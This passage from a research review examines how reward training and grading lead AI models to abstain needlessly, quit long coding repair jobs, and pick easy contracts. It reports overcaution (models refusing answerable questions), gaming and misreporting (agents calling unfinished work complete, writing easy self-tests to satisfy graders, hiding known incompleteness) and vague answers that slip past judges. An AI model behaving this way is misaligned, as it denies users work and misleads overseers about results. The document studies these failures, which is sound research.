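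When all the questions in the first stage used the simpler reward, the model permanently stopped abstaining, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly will get it right at least once in eight attempts about 57 percent of the time, and KARL then penalizes abstaining as much as an error. The method therefore limits avoidance partly by encouraging guesses that are probably wrong, including some that Chow's threshold would rule out at λ = 1.

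Gao and colleagues also found that vague responses could escape the penalty. When they had a language model judge responses as right, wrong or abstaining, training produced vague responses, which the judge could count as right if they contained the answer and as abstaining if they didn't. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to detect phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the other responses to the judge.

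### Penalising needless abstention

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information, such as one that asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 70 percent answerable questions and 30 percent unanswerable ones. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also identified what was missing. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer earned 0. The researchers then varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions.

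| Penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | Right answers, answerable questions | Needless abstentions, answerable questions | Abstentions, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model loses nothing by abstaining on a question it would have got wrong, and gains if the question turns out to be unanswerable. Suppose a question has a 40 percent chance of being unanswerable, and the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it if it is answerable. Attempting it earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining and correctly naming the missing information earns 0.4. A penalty of 1 lowers the average for abstaining to −0.2, so the model scores higher by attempting the question.

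The penalty removed most of the extra needless abstentions, though the model still declined to answer a fifth of the answerable questions. It kept its performance on answerable questions relative to the untrained model, as Liang and colleagues report, but learning to abstain lowered its share of right answers by about 10 percentage points compared with a version they trained without unanswerable questions. That version got 67.5 percent of the answerable questions right and needlessly abstained on only 0.5 percent. The penalty also requires the developer to know which questions are answerable, which is easy for questions written in pairs and much harder for requests from real users.

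### How training can overshoot the threshold

These experiments show excessive abstention but do less to explain it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) explains mathematically how a model can end up refusing nearly everything under a rule to answer what it knows.

Let $v$ be the log-odds that the model answers a question, so that its probability of answering is $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $v_0$ is the original log-odds and β the strength of the penalty, training changes $v$ in proportion to

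$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m(q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big)$$

The first term in the brackets is the push from the reward, and the second is the pull back towards the original model, which should stop $v$ from drifting too far. Both are multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.00002 when it answers twice in 100,000. When the model rarely answers, the pull back is therefore weakened along with the push from the reward.

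The KL penalty is also too small to rule out total abstention. If a model originally answered 88 percent of the time, never answering produces a divergence of about 2.1. With β = 0.001, a typical value, the penalty is about 0.002 points per question. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and standard training measures it in the direction that allows total abstention. Che and colleagues show that measuring it in the other direction would keep the answering rate from falling below a level proportional to β.

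The fading alone doesn't cause a collapse. If each question had its own $v$, the brackets would still have the right sign, and a question with $q$ well above the threshold would move towards an answer. Che and colleagues prove that within their simplified model a collapse needs three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the average $q$ is below $t^*$.
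2. The questions share a *bounded readout*. The model decides whether to answer each one from a common signal with a limited range, so a push on some questions moves the rest.
3. Abstaining is a separate action that the model can take during training.

Training on hard questions can also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Suppose λ = 4.5, and 80 percent of questions are hard, with $q$ = 0.25, while 20 percent are easy, with $q$ = 0.95. Answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one earns +0.725. Weighted by frequency, the hard questions contribute −2.5 and the easy ones +0.145. If the decision to answer depends largely on a term shared by both kinds of question, the hard questions lower that term for the easy ones too. The model can recover by relying more on the signal that separates easy from hard, but its weight on that signal grows only with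 the logarithm of training time.

A developer could easily miss the collapse because the average reward rises as the model answers fewer questions. In this example, answering everything earns about −2.36 points per question and answering nothing earns zero. Che and colleagues predict that the reward approaches zero at a rate of roughly one over the training time, which looks like an ordinary learning curve. Tracking the number of questions answered would reveal the problem immediately.

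### Five hundred questions the model could still answer

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on short trivia questions with λ = 4.5. Of the training questions, 80 percent were hard, meaning the model got them right 15 to 35 percent of the time, and the rest were easy, meaning it got them right at least 90 percent of the time. They made the model start each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of an attempt. They then tracked 500 easy questions held out of training.

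In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer them correctly. When the researchers removed the option to refuse and had it attempt each question 256 times, its average accuracy stayed between 94 and 97 percent, above the 82 percent threshold.

Each run had a matching control in which the hard questions contributed no reward signal. Everything else stayed the same, including the random numbers and the pull from the hard questions towards the original model. In all three controls, the median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that rewards on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the pull towards the original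 model was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

A single run with the larger Qwen2.5 7B gave a more mixed result. Before training, the model declined about half of the questions it could answer when given the option to decline. Its median probability of answering fell sharply by step ten and stayed near one in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. The median then rose to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still often declined some questions. The theory allows for late recovery, but a developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have had a model that almost never answered.

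The researchers checked 3,600 of the automatic grades by hand. Most of the errors were right answers marked wrong, so the models knew somewhat more than the figures suggest. It is less certain how far the results apply elsewhere, because both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, the questions were short and graded immediately, and the researchers designed the training mixture so that answering every question would lose points. The experiment shows that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

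### When normalisation changes the penalty

The experiment with 500 questions used a simple baseline. The common form of GRPO also divides each score by the spread of rewards in its group. Che and colleagues show that this division can replace the developer's penalty with a different one.

Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and earn 0, and one attempts an answer that earns $r$. The group mean is $r/8$, so the attempt differs from it by $7r/8$. Dividing that by the standard deviation, $|r|\sqrt{7}/8$, cancels the size of $r$ and gives $+\sqrt{7}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{7}$ for a wrong one, or about ±2.65. The penalty for a wrong answer, which should be 4.5 times the reward for a right one, is now equal to it, as if λ were 1, and the threshold moves to one half.

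This happens only when attempts are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When attempts are more common, normalisation changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. For a question with a 70 percent chance of success and λ = 4.5, training therefore discourages attempts while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. The answering rate settles at a level that depends on group size. A model could so end up refusing many questions it can answer while still guessing at some it should decline.

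Some training systems discard groups of responses that all got the same score and sample new groups. Each training step then moves the model further on average, but it also needs more responses. Che and colleagues prove that the average movement per sampled response stays the same, so this filtering cannot prevent the collapse.

### Always answer, and report a confidence

Che and colleagues fix this by training the model without the option to abstain. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The developer scores the report with the Brier rule, $1 - (Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $q$ is the true chance of being right, the expected score changes with $c$ at the rate $2(q-c)$, so the best report is always $c = q$. No factor in this rate vanishes when the model becomes cautious, so training pushes a confidence that is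 too low back up.

A product applies Chow's threshold only when people use the model. A product with λ = 4.5 would show the answer if the reported confidence were above 82 percent and "I don't know" otherwise. Another product could use a lower threshold with the same model without retraining it.

If a model were scored only on how accurately it reports its confidence, it could raise its score on hard questions by deliberately answering them wrong and saying so. A model that reports its confidence accurately earns $1 - q(1-q)$ on average, where $q$ is its chance of answering correctly. It earns 0.76 on a question it gets right 40 percent of the time and 1 on a question it always gets wrong. Adding a reward of α for each right answer removes this incentive if α is above 1. With α = 2, the value the researchers used, the model earns 1.56 and 1 on the same two questions.

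The same training mixture now had the opposite effect on the 1.5B model. The share of questions it would answer in use rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. In a single run, the 7B model attempted 98 percent of cases and reached 94 percent accuracy. However, the confidence came from a separate reading of the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues did not test the repair on a model that states its confidence in words.

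### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL's models abstained often, but not on every question. Che and colleagues offer two reasons. TruthRL used λ = 1, so its threshold was already one half and normalisation could not change it. Its training questions may also have been easy enough that answering them all didn't lose points.

The lower penalty weakens the incentive to abstain. In the mixture of 80 percent hard and 20 percent easy questions, answering every question loses about 0.22 points per question at λ = 1, a tenth of the loss at λ = 4.5. The argument about easy questions fits some of the results better than others. On CRAG with documents, the untrained Llama got 48.8 percent right and 43.5 percent wrong and abstained on the rest, so answering everything would have roughly broken even. Without documents, it got 53 percent wrong on average across the four benchmarks, so answering everything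 would have lost points even if it had known the answer to every question it declined. Yet training didn't lead to total abstention there either. The training questions may have been easier than the test questions, or the decision to abstain may carry over less from one question to another when a model writes its refusals freely.

The KARL experiments suggest that neither λ = 1 nor freely worded refusals fully prevent a model from learning to abstain on everything. Before training, Llama answered fewer than 40 percent of NaturalQuestions correctly. After training with the same reward as TruthRL, it abstained on every question. Gao and colleagues ran no control like Che's, so the cause may have been different.

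AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard that scores answers with λ = 1, gives a rough indication of how many current models meet the first condition for collapse. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer from this that further training with the same rule would at first push most of these models towards abstaining. Their inference assumes that each model declines whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level. The models listed at launch are also now at least a generation old.

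### Forcing an attempt

Making a model answer questions it declined can help separate avoidance from justified refusal. Researchers remove the option to decline and compare the model's success rate with the threshold. On Che's 500 questions, the success rate was about 95 percent and the threshold was 82 percent, so the refusals were mistakes by the developer's own rule. The control then linked those refusals to the reward. Together, these results meet both parts of the definition of hard-case avoidance, except that the questions were hard only in that the model treated them as hard.

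One attempt per question isn't enough to tell whether a model can answer it. Even eight right answers out of eight would show with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is above 69 percent, and showing that it is above 82 percent takes 15 out of 15. Too few attempts can also make a solvable question look impossible. When Gao and colleagues used four responses per question instead of eight to judge whether a model could answer it, the trained model's accuracy fell from 42.7 to 32.2 percent. They attribute the drop to questions that the model could solve but that were wrongly marked as unknown based on only four responses.

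The right threshold also depends on what happens to a declined question. If a reliable person or search engine would answer it instead, a model with a 70 percent chance of being correct may be right to decline, even though it should answer under λ = 1. Forcing the model to attempt the question shows how it would have done, but the value of the alternative has to be estimated separately.

Attempting a trivia question 256 times takes little compute, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Wei and colleagues used 256 attempts per question before training to find the ones a model never got right. Running their trained models again without the option to abstain would show how many of the MuSiQue refusals were needless. Far fewer forced attempts are practical on tasks that take hours, have no answer key or can do damage when they fail.

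## Coding agents that abandon long repair jobs

A repair job in a codebase can take a hundred steps, compared with one for answering or declining a trivia question. A coding agent can drop the job at any point, even if nobody has given it the option to decline. An experiment from August 2026 tested whether an agent gives up more readily on longer jobs. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model that doesn't write out reasoning before it acts.

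The researchers borrowed their task from *Why do models task game?*, a post about models that make a task look complete without completing it. The post leaves open whether a model tries less on tasks it is averse to.

### Ten, 51 or 258 errors

The agent has to write a pre-commit hook for a small Python package. A pre-commit hook is a script that runs each time someone tries to commit (save) a change to the project's history. This one must run mypy, which checks whether code uses data types consistently, and block the commit if mypy finds errors. The agent then has to commit a small marker file with the hook in place. Because the package already contains type errors, a correct hook blocks the agent's own commit. Under its instructions, the agent must also fix any errors that come up.

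The researchers set the number of errors to 10, 51 or 258 and ran the agent 100 times at each level. They scored each run by its results, such as whether the agent made a commit and whether mypy still found errors, and ignored the agent's own account of its work.

| Type errors | Runs that quit without committing | Quitting runs with no edits | Median steps before quitting | Median mypy runs before quitting |
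|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 of 100 | 2% (1 of 58) | 56 | 6 |
| 51 | 64 of 100 | 78% (50 of 64) | 20 | 2 |
| 258 | 76 of 100 | 93% (71 of 76) | 17 | 2 |

The rise in quitting is fairly modest. With 100 runs per level, the true difference between 10 and 258 errors could be anywhere from about 5 to 31 percentage points. The amount of work the agent did before quitting changed more. As errors increased from 10 to 51 to 258, the number of runs (out of 100 at each level) in which the agent quit without editing the code rose from 1 to 50 to 71, while the number in which it made some edits and then quit fell from 57 to 14 to 5. Most of this change came between 10 and 51 errors, even though a repair takes only about one line per error.

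The rate at which Qwen cheated by forcing a commit past the errors, however, didn't detectably rise with the number of errors. But in another task from the original post, DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated more when credit was all-or-nothing.

### What partial credit changed

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of errors at 258 and added one of two notes about grading to the prompt. In the all-or-nothing note, they told the agent that it would get full credit for a commit that passed the hook and nothing for partial fixes. In the partial-credit note, they promised credit in proportion to the share of errors fixed, even without a commit. The agent began a repair and checked it with mypy in 1 run out of 100 with the all-or-nothing note and in 41 with the partial-credit note. It never finished the job, and in 18 of the partial-credit runs it ran out of steps while still making repairs.

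Without any note about grading, 2 runs in 100 had begun a checked repair. The all-or-nothing note therefore made almost no difference, and the promise of partial credit accounts for nearly all of the effect.

A simple calculation shows why an agent that responds to credit might behave this way. Suppose it has a 98 percent chance of fixing each error, independently of the others, and each repair costs it 0.001 points in time or effort. If it attempts all $N$ errors under all-or-nothing grading, it earns on average

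$$0.98^N - 0.001N$$

This comes to 0.81 points for 10 errors, 0.31 for 51 and −0.25 for 258. Quitting at once earns 0, so it is the better choice for the longest job. This is like the threshold bonus in the 100-case example, except that the threshold applies within a single job. With proportional credit, attempting all 258 repairs earns 0.98 − 0.258, or about 0.72 points. The first repair is then worth almost four times the points deducted for attempting it, even if the agent stops there, whereas under all-or-nothing grading it is worth nothing unless the other 257 also succeed.

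The calculation depends on effort having a cost, since otherwise even a small chance of success would be reason enough to start.

The agent received no credit in either version, and its response doesn't prove that it wanted any. An agent that only wanted to follow instructions might have started more repairs, because a note offering credit for partial fixes implies that the user would welcome them.

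Partial credit also better reflects how much the repairs help the user, because someone who inherits 50 errors has less to fix than someone who inherits 258. But counting errors can give a misleading score. In one partial-credit run, the agent rewrote three files and scored 0.996 because mypy reported only one error at the end, a syntax error in one of the rewritten files. Mypy normally stops at a syntax error without checking the rest of the code, so many of the original errors may have remained.

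### Avoidance and its rivals

Inability partly explains the result. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Coder-30B solved about half of 102 tasks from a standard set, so it can handle ordinary repairs. But it properly completed the 10-error job in only 15 of 100 runs and never completed the longer ones, so it would have been right to expect to fall short at 258 errors. Inability doesn't explain why it so rarely started that job, because it started in 41 runs when given a few sentences about grading. It is less clear whether those attempts did more good than quitting, because the researchers didn't check the quality of the partial repairs.

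The agent also had a limit of 100 steps, which the researchers said was too few to fix all 258 errors. But the runs that quit on that job stopped at a median of 17 steps, so the limit didn't cut them short. The limit also doesn't explain why half of all runs on the 51-error job ended without an edit, since the agent could have made one repair per step with 49 steps to spare.

The agent may have thought its job was only to install the hook, as some of its closing messages suggest. But with 10 errors, 57 of the 58 runs that quit edited the code, so the same instructions usually led to repairs. The all-or-nothing note said that only a passing commit counted, which should have made a simple misunderstanding less common. The agent still almost never began repairs.

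The researchers favour a fourth explanation, that the agent quit by reflex when it saw a large number of errors. The agent ran mypy and received the full list of errors, but never used it to estimate the work. This explanation is hard to test here because the number of errors and the amount of work rose together. A better test would include 258 errors that a single edit could remove, or ten that each needed a redesign. But the number can't be the whole explanation, because the agent faced 258 errors under both grading notes.

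Quitting by reflex could still count as hard-case avoidance if training on rewards produced the reflex. The researchers did not train the model, so their experiment shows that it tends to quit but not where that tendency came from. If the reward is for passing tests, a failed attempt and an abandoned job score the same, so training would favour quitting only if something else, such as a length penalty, put long attempts at a disadvantage.

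Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, is based mostly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, the models often stopped early and skipped the parts they were most likely to get wrong. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded them for leaving out work that might visibly fail. But Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so it may have learned to finish before the system cut it off, which would have little to do with difficulty. Training two copies of a model on long repair jobs, one with all-or-nothing credit and one with partial credit, would test the cause more directly.

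### Unfinished jobs reported as finished

In one run with 258 errors, the agent installed the hook, tried to commit and stopped after 12 steps and 19 seconds. In its final message, it presented the blocked commit as proof that the hook was "working correctly". In a run with the all-or-nothing note, the agent claimed that the existing errors were "not part of the requirements", although the prompt had told it to fix them.

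In both messages, the agent admitted that errors remained, so a careful reader could have seen that the job was unfinished. Someone who only counted jobs the agent called complete would have recorded two successes. The researchers don't say how many runs ended this way. If all 76 quitting runs at 258 errors did, a manager relying on the messages would have seen a completion rate of at least 76 percent for a job that no run completed. When a model answers "I don't know", there is at least a record that it declined the question. If developers trained an agent with a grader that accepted such completion messages as proof, they would reward the agent for abandoning the work.

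Models other than Qwen also give misleading reports. *Why do models task game?* tested 20 models and found that many gave misleading final reports even though their reasoning showed no plan to deceive. Often the reasoning before the report contained little more than a note that it was time to summarise the work. In the hook task, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B afterwards whether its work was fully complete and correct. In 92 percent of cases, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it wasn't, but it admitted this in its answer in only 33 percent. Greenblatt found that Claude usually admitted the omission when he asked a similar question. Asking the agent directly is therefore a useful check only for some models.

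In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Yuqian Fu describes another way an agent can report unfinished work as done. While training and testing large coding agents, Fu saw them guess which tests a grader would run, write a few easy tests of their own and stop as soon as those passed. The agents didn't tamper with the real tests or copy in expected answers, so a monitor looking for cheating might find nothing. Fu attributes this behavior to reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

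Qwen's case fits this description only in part. Mypy was a real check, and it visibly failed. The agent seems to have replaced the goal of making the commit pass with an easier one, installing a hook that blocks bad code, and the failed commit met that goal. Its output mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 partial-credit runs and 19 of the all-or-nothing runs, and it wrote no reasoning that could show whether it was thinking about a grader.

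An agent can also stop once its work passes a check that is too easy, even when it isn't guessing how it will be graded. *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested* found that agents without access to the final test wrote genuine but incomplete software libraries, because the tests they chose for themselves didn't cover some of the required behaviour. The study covered only 18 runs across three conditions. Fu reports that better training examples, or a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, help a great deal, but says the cause remains unclear.

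### Reasoning models and the opposite fault

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they act, had mixed results in tests. One such model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs of the original hook task with 258 errors. It typically wrote a hook that checked only the files in the current commit. The original prompt didn't explicitly tell the model to fix the errors, so the result isn't directly comparable with Qwen's.

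*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) gave agents 104 specifications and asked them to build a complete Python library from each, with no limit on the number of turns. The thinking version of Qwen3 declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49.0 percent of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The paper suggests that Qwen3's reasoning convinced it that its code was correct. The thinking version averaged 70 turns and passed 13.8 percent of the tests on average. The version without extended reasoning averaged 213 turns but passed only 17.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed to declare completion on 84.5 percent of the tasks, mostly because it stopped to wait for the user, much as Composer put off edits by asking questions.

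Many agents have the opposite fault and keep working when they are stuck. Chen and colleagues put obstacles in the way of otherwise solvable repairs, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents from eight models used up their whole budget of 80 steps in 34 percent of runs. The two Qwen3-Coder models did so in fewer than 1 percent of runs. They usually closed the job and marked the result as unverified, an option the system gave every agent. On average, agents from the eight models made about 39 more tool calls after they had enough evidence to know they were stuck. A tendency to close jobs early may therefore be partly a trait of the Qwen3-Coder family. The unverified label also gives the user a more honest record than Qwen's messages in the hook experiment did.

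Agents often keep working after they have succeeded. *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in solved repair tasks, a median of 35 to 60 percent of an agent's steps came after its first correct patch, and that later edits sometimes broke the repair.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) comes closer to a test of case selection. In it, reasoning models answered several questions within a shared budget, so time spent on one question left less for the others. The models mostly worked in the order the questions appeared. The correlation between difficulty and the order of attempts was −0.03 with five questions and only +0.18 with twenty. Once the models started a hard question, they tended to keep going, and the number of points at stake made little difference.

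## Language models that choose which paid jobs to accept

An agent that picks jobs from a list must recognise the hard ones from their descriptions if it is to avoid them. The agent in the pre-commit experiment, by contrast, found out how many errors it faced only after it had started.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how well language models can predict their own success. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a public set. The researchers then had the models attempt the tasks separately and compared the results with the estimates.

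Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. But an overconfident model can still distinguish the tasks it can solve from those it can't. If it estimates a 95 percent chance of success on every task it can solve and 85 percent on every task it can't, its estimates are far too high on average but still separate the two groups perfectly. The researchers therefore also measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a random task it solves than to a random task it fails. An AUROC of 0.5 means the estimates separate the tasks no better than chance, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. Most models scored above 0.5. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they could solve.

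Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model could privately solve a short task and then "predict" the result. Outside the laboratory, an agent that can finish a job in a minute could do the work first and accept the contract only if its solution seemed right, which a human contractor can rarely afford to do.

### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models use their estimates of success when deciding which work to accept. In each trial, they offered a model nine imaginary work contracts, one after another. Each contract described a Python task and paid $1 for a correct solution, with a $1 penalty for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. The history stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn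 from its results, although its weights never changed.

The researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can form 512 different patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through all 512, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted everything or declined everything would break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the set, so for these two models they replaced the tasks that didn't fit the pattern.

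By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed around zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model's predicted success rate stayed above 50%, even after a run of failures.

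The instructions probably contributed to the caution. They told the model to maximise profit and to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, and they described past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment shows that some models can act on such advice, but it doesn't show that they would become choosy without it.

### Accepting less without choosing better

The models that earned more had barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and Sonnet 3.5 hadn't improved at all. Their profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

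This can happen because a model that accepts nearly every offer makes almost no use of its ability to tell solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 receives 100 offers, 50 of them solvable. It could produce either of the first two rows below, depending only on how confident it must be before it accepts.

| Contracts accepted | Solvable, accepted | Unsolvable, accepted | Profit | Solvable, refused |
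|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 49 | 46 | $3 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | $14 | 18 |
| 50, with perfect foresight | 50 | 0 | $50 | 0 |

In the second row, the model turns down 45 more contracts than in the first, 17 that it would have won and 28 that it would have lost. It earns $11 more, but the number of clients with solvable jobs who get nothing rises from one to 18.

The share of solvable jobs that a model refuses follows from two numbers that Barkan and colleagues measured. If $A$ is the share of contracts it accepts and $\pi$ is its average profit in dollars per contract offered, then

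$$\text{share of solvable jobs refused} = 1 - A - \pi$$

In the second row this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.14, or 36 percent. A model that accepts half of the offers, as Sonnet 3.5 did, refuses no solvable jobs only if it earns the full 50 cents per offer. If it earns 20 cents, it refuses 30 percent of the solvable jobs. An acceptance rate of 50 percent matches the share of jobs that are solvable, but a model with that rate can still refuse many solvable jobs and accept many unsolvable ones.

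These refusals don't fit the definition of hard-case avoidance well. Every model had solved the tasks in the solvable contracts, so a model that refused one had mistaken an easy case for a hard one. Refusing the unsolvable contracts was justified, since an attempt would only have produced faulty code. Avoidance could appear on tasks between these extremes, where an attempt often fails but is still worth making for the client. The experiment had no such tasks, because the researchers left out the 676 that some models had solved and others had failed. They also kept the penalty equal to the payment, so they didn't test a penalty larger than the client's loss. Such a penalty can lead to avoidance, as it can when models are allowed to answer "I don't know".

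### Caution that offsets overconfidence

Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models acted on the confidence they reported. They grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, then looked in each group for a cut-off estimate above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. A single cut-off in each group correctly predicted nearly all of a model's decisions. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, and the poor results came mostly from estimates that were too high.

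The cut-offs also show how much a model dislikes losing. Let $u(w)$ be the value a model puts on having $w$ dollars. At the cut-off $p_T$ it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

If each dollar were worth the same to a model, $p_T$ would be one half, which is Chow's threshold when a failure costs as much as a success earns. All the models were risk-averse, with a $p_T$ above one half. A $p_T$ of 75 percent, for example, would mean that losing a dollar weighed three times as heavily as winning one. Most models were somewhat less risk-averse when they were more than $2 in debt, so an agent that is losing money may accept jobs that it would turn down when ahead.

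Risk aversion and overconfidence partly cancel out, so correcting only the overconfidence could make a model refuse more jobs that are worth accepting. A model that overestimates its chance of success on every job by 25 percentage points, and accepts only jobs it rates above 75 percent, accepts exactly the jobs with a true chance above 50 percent, as an accurate, risk-neutral model would. If its developers corrected the estimates but left the cut-off at 75 percent, it would start refusing jobs with a 70 percent chance of success, which are worth 40 cents each on average.

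### Learning to see failure coming

An agent can also drop a job after accepting it, if the first steps go badly. Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on nearly 500 real software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every call. The estimates improved in only some of the models, although the researchers had expected them to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their ability to tell which repairs they would complete improved over the first steps but later fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete and more slowly on those they wouldn't. An agent like this could best identify its likely failures soon after starting. The reasoning models did no better than the others, even though they could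 use their reasoning in this test.

Training can improve such forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a way to train an agent to report, at each step, how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. In several environments, a weak agent's reported confidence became a reliable early signal of the result. The method is meant to help a system decide when to continue, check its work or call in a human. An agent paid by results could use the same signal to protect its record by dropping cases it would probably fail.

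The newest models given the contracts were GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so the results may understate what current models can predict. Models had limited ability to sort tasks in 2025, but this is weak protection against avoidance because that ability could improve quickly.

### A simulated job market

In the contract experiment, a failure cost a dollar and had no further consequences. In most markets, a failure also makes the next client less willing to hire. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, describe how an AI agent might take this into account. It accepts a job if the expected payment exceeds the cost of the work, including any income it would lose later through a damaged reputation. Clients see only the public record, while the agent can also test its own ability privately, so it usually knows better than they do how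 a job will go. The surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania had a similar advantage.

Two of these researchers helped build AI-Work, a simulated job market described in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026), a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In the main comparison, eight language models competed with two simple bidding programs over 100 rounds. Up to 16 jobs appeared in each round, spread over four types of work, with typical budgets of $4 to $10. In each round, an agent could either train in one type of work or bid on up to five jobs and win at most three.

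Each agent has a skill between 0 and 1 in every type of work, which starts at 0.4 and rises with training. Nobody can see these skills, but each agent's reputation in each type is public. The platform ranks bids by the score $R^{0.6}/x^{0.4}$, where $R$ is the agent's reputation and $x$ is its bid divided by the client's budget, with a small random term to account for clients' tastes. When an agent wins a job, the simulation gives the work a quality score $y$ between 0 and 1.

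In most of the experiments, agents earn their full bid regardless of the quality of their work, which gives them little immediate reason to improve. Chiu and colleagues compared this flat fee with performance pay, which multiplies the bid by the quality score. Performance pay raised their measure of client benefit in every version of the market they tried, from 0.31 to 0.66 on average. Agents also trained more on average, though this effect varied with how the reputation system worked.

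### What one bad score costs

AI-Work keeps two running totals for each agent and type of work: $r$ for good evidence and $s$ for bad. A new quality score $y$ changes them to

$$r' = \lambda r + y, \qquad s' = \lambda s + (1-y)$$

where λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. The agent's reputation is then

$$R = \frac{r' + Wa}{r' + s' + W}$$

Here $a$ is agents' recent average score in this type of work, and $W$ sets how much that average counts. The average gives an agent with no record a starting reputation.

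Suppose an agent has totals of 9 good and 1 bad, with $W = 1$, $a = 0.5$ and λ = 1, so that past scores keep their full weight. Its reputation is 9.5/11, or 0.864. If it takes on a hard job and scores 0.4, the totals become 9.4 and 1.6 and its reputation drops to 9.9/12, or 0.825. It would then have to lower its bids by about 6.6 percent to rank as high as before. If it declines the job, its reputation stays at 0.864.

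If the formula does not include forgetting, any new score below the agent's current reputation lowers that reputation. Even a good score of 0.8 would hurt the agent in the example. More jobs therefore become unattractive as an agent's record improves, as they do in the 100-case example when pay is based on the average success rate. The formula also does not account for added value.

A low score reduces an agent's reputation less when its record is long. With totals of 90 and 10, the same hard job would lower the reputation only from 0.896 to 0.891, so hard cases hurt newcomers most. Forgetting makes a low score more damaging because it keeps every record short. At AI-Work's default of λ = 0.5, the two totals can never add up to more than 2. If $a$ is still 0.5, an agent that has always scored 0.9 would have a reputation of 0.767, and a single score of 0.4 would cut this to 0.6. The agent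 would then have to bid about 31 percent less to keep its rank, but two more jobs at 0.9 would restore three-quarters of the lost reputation.

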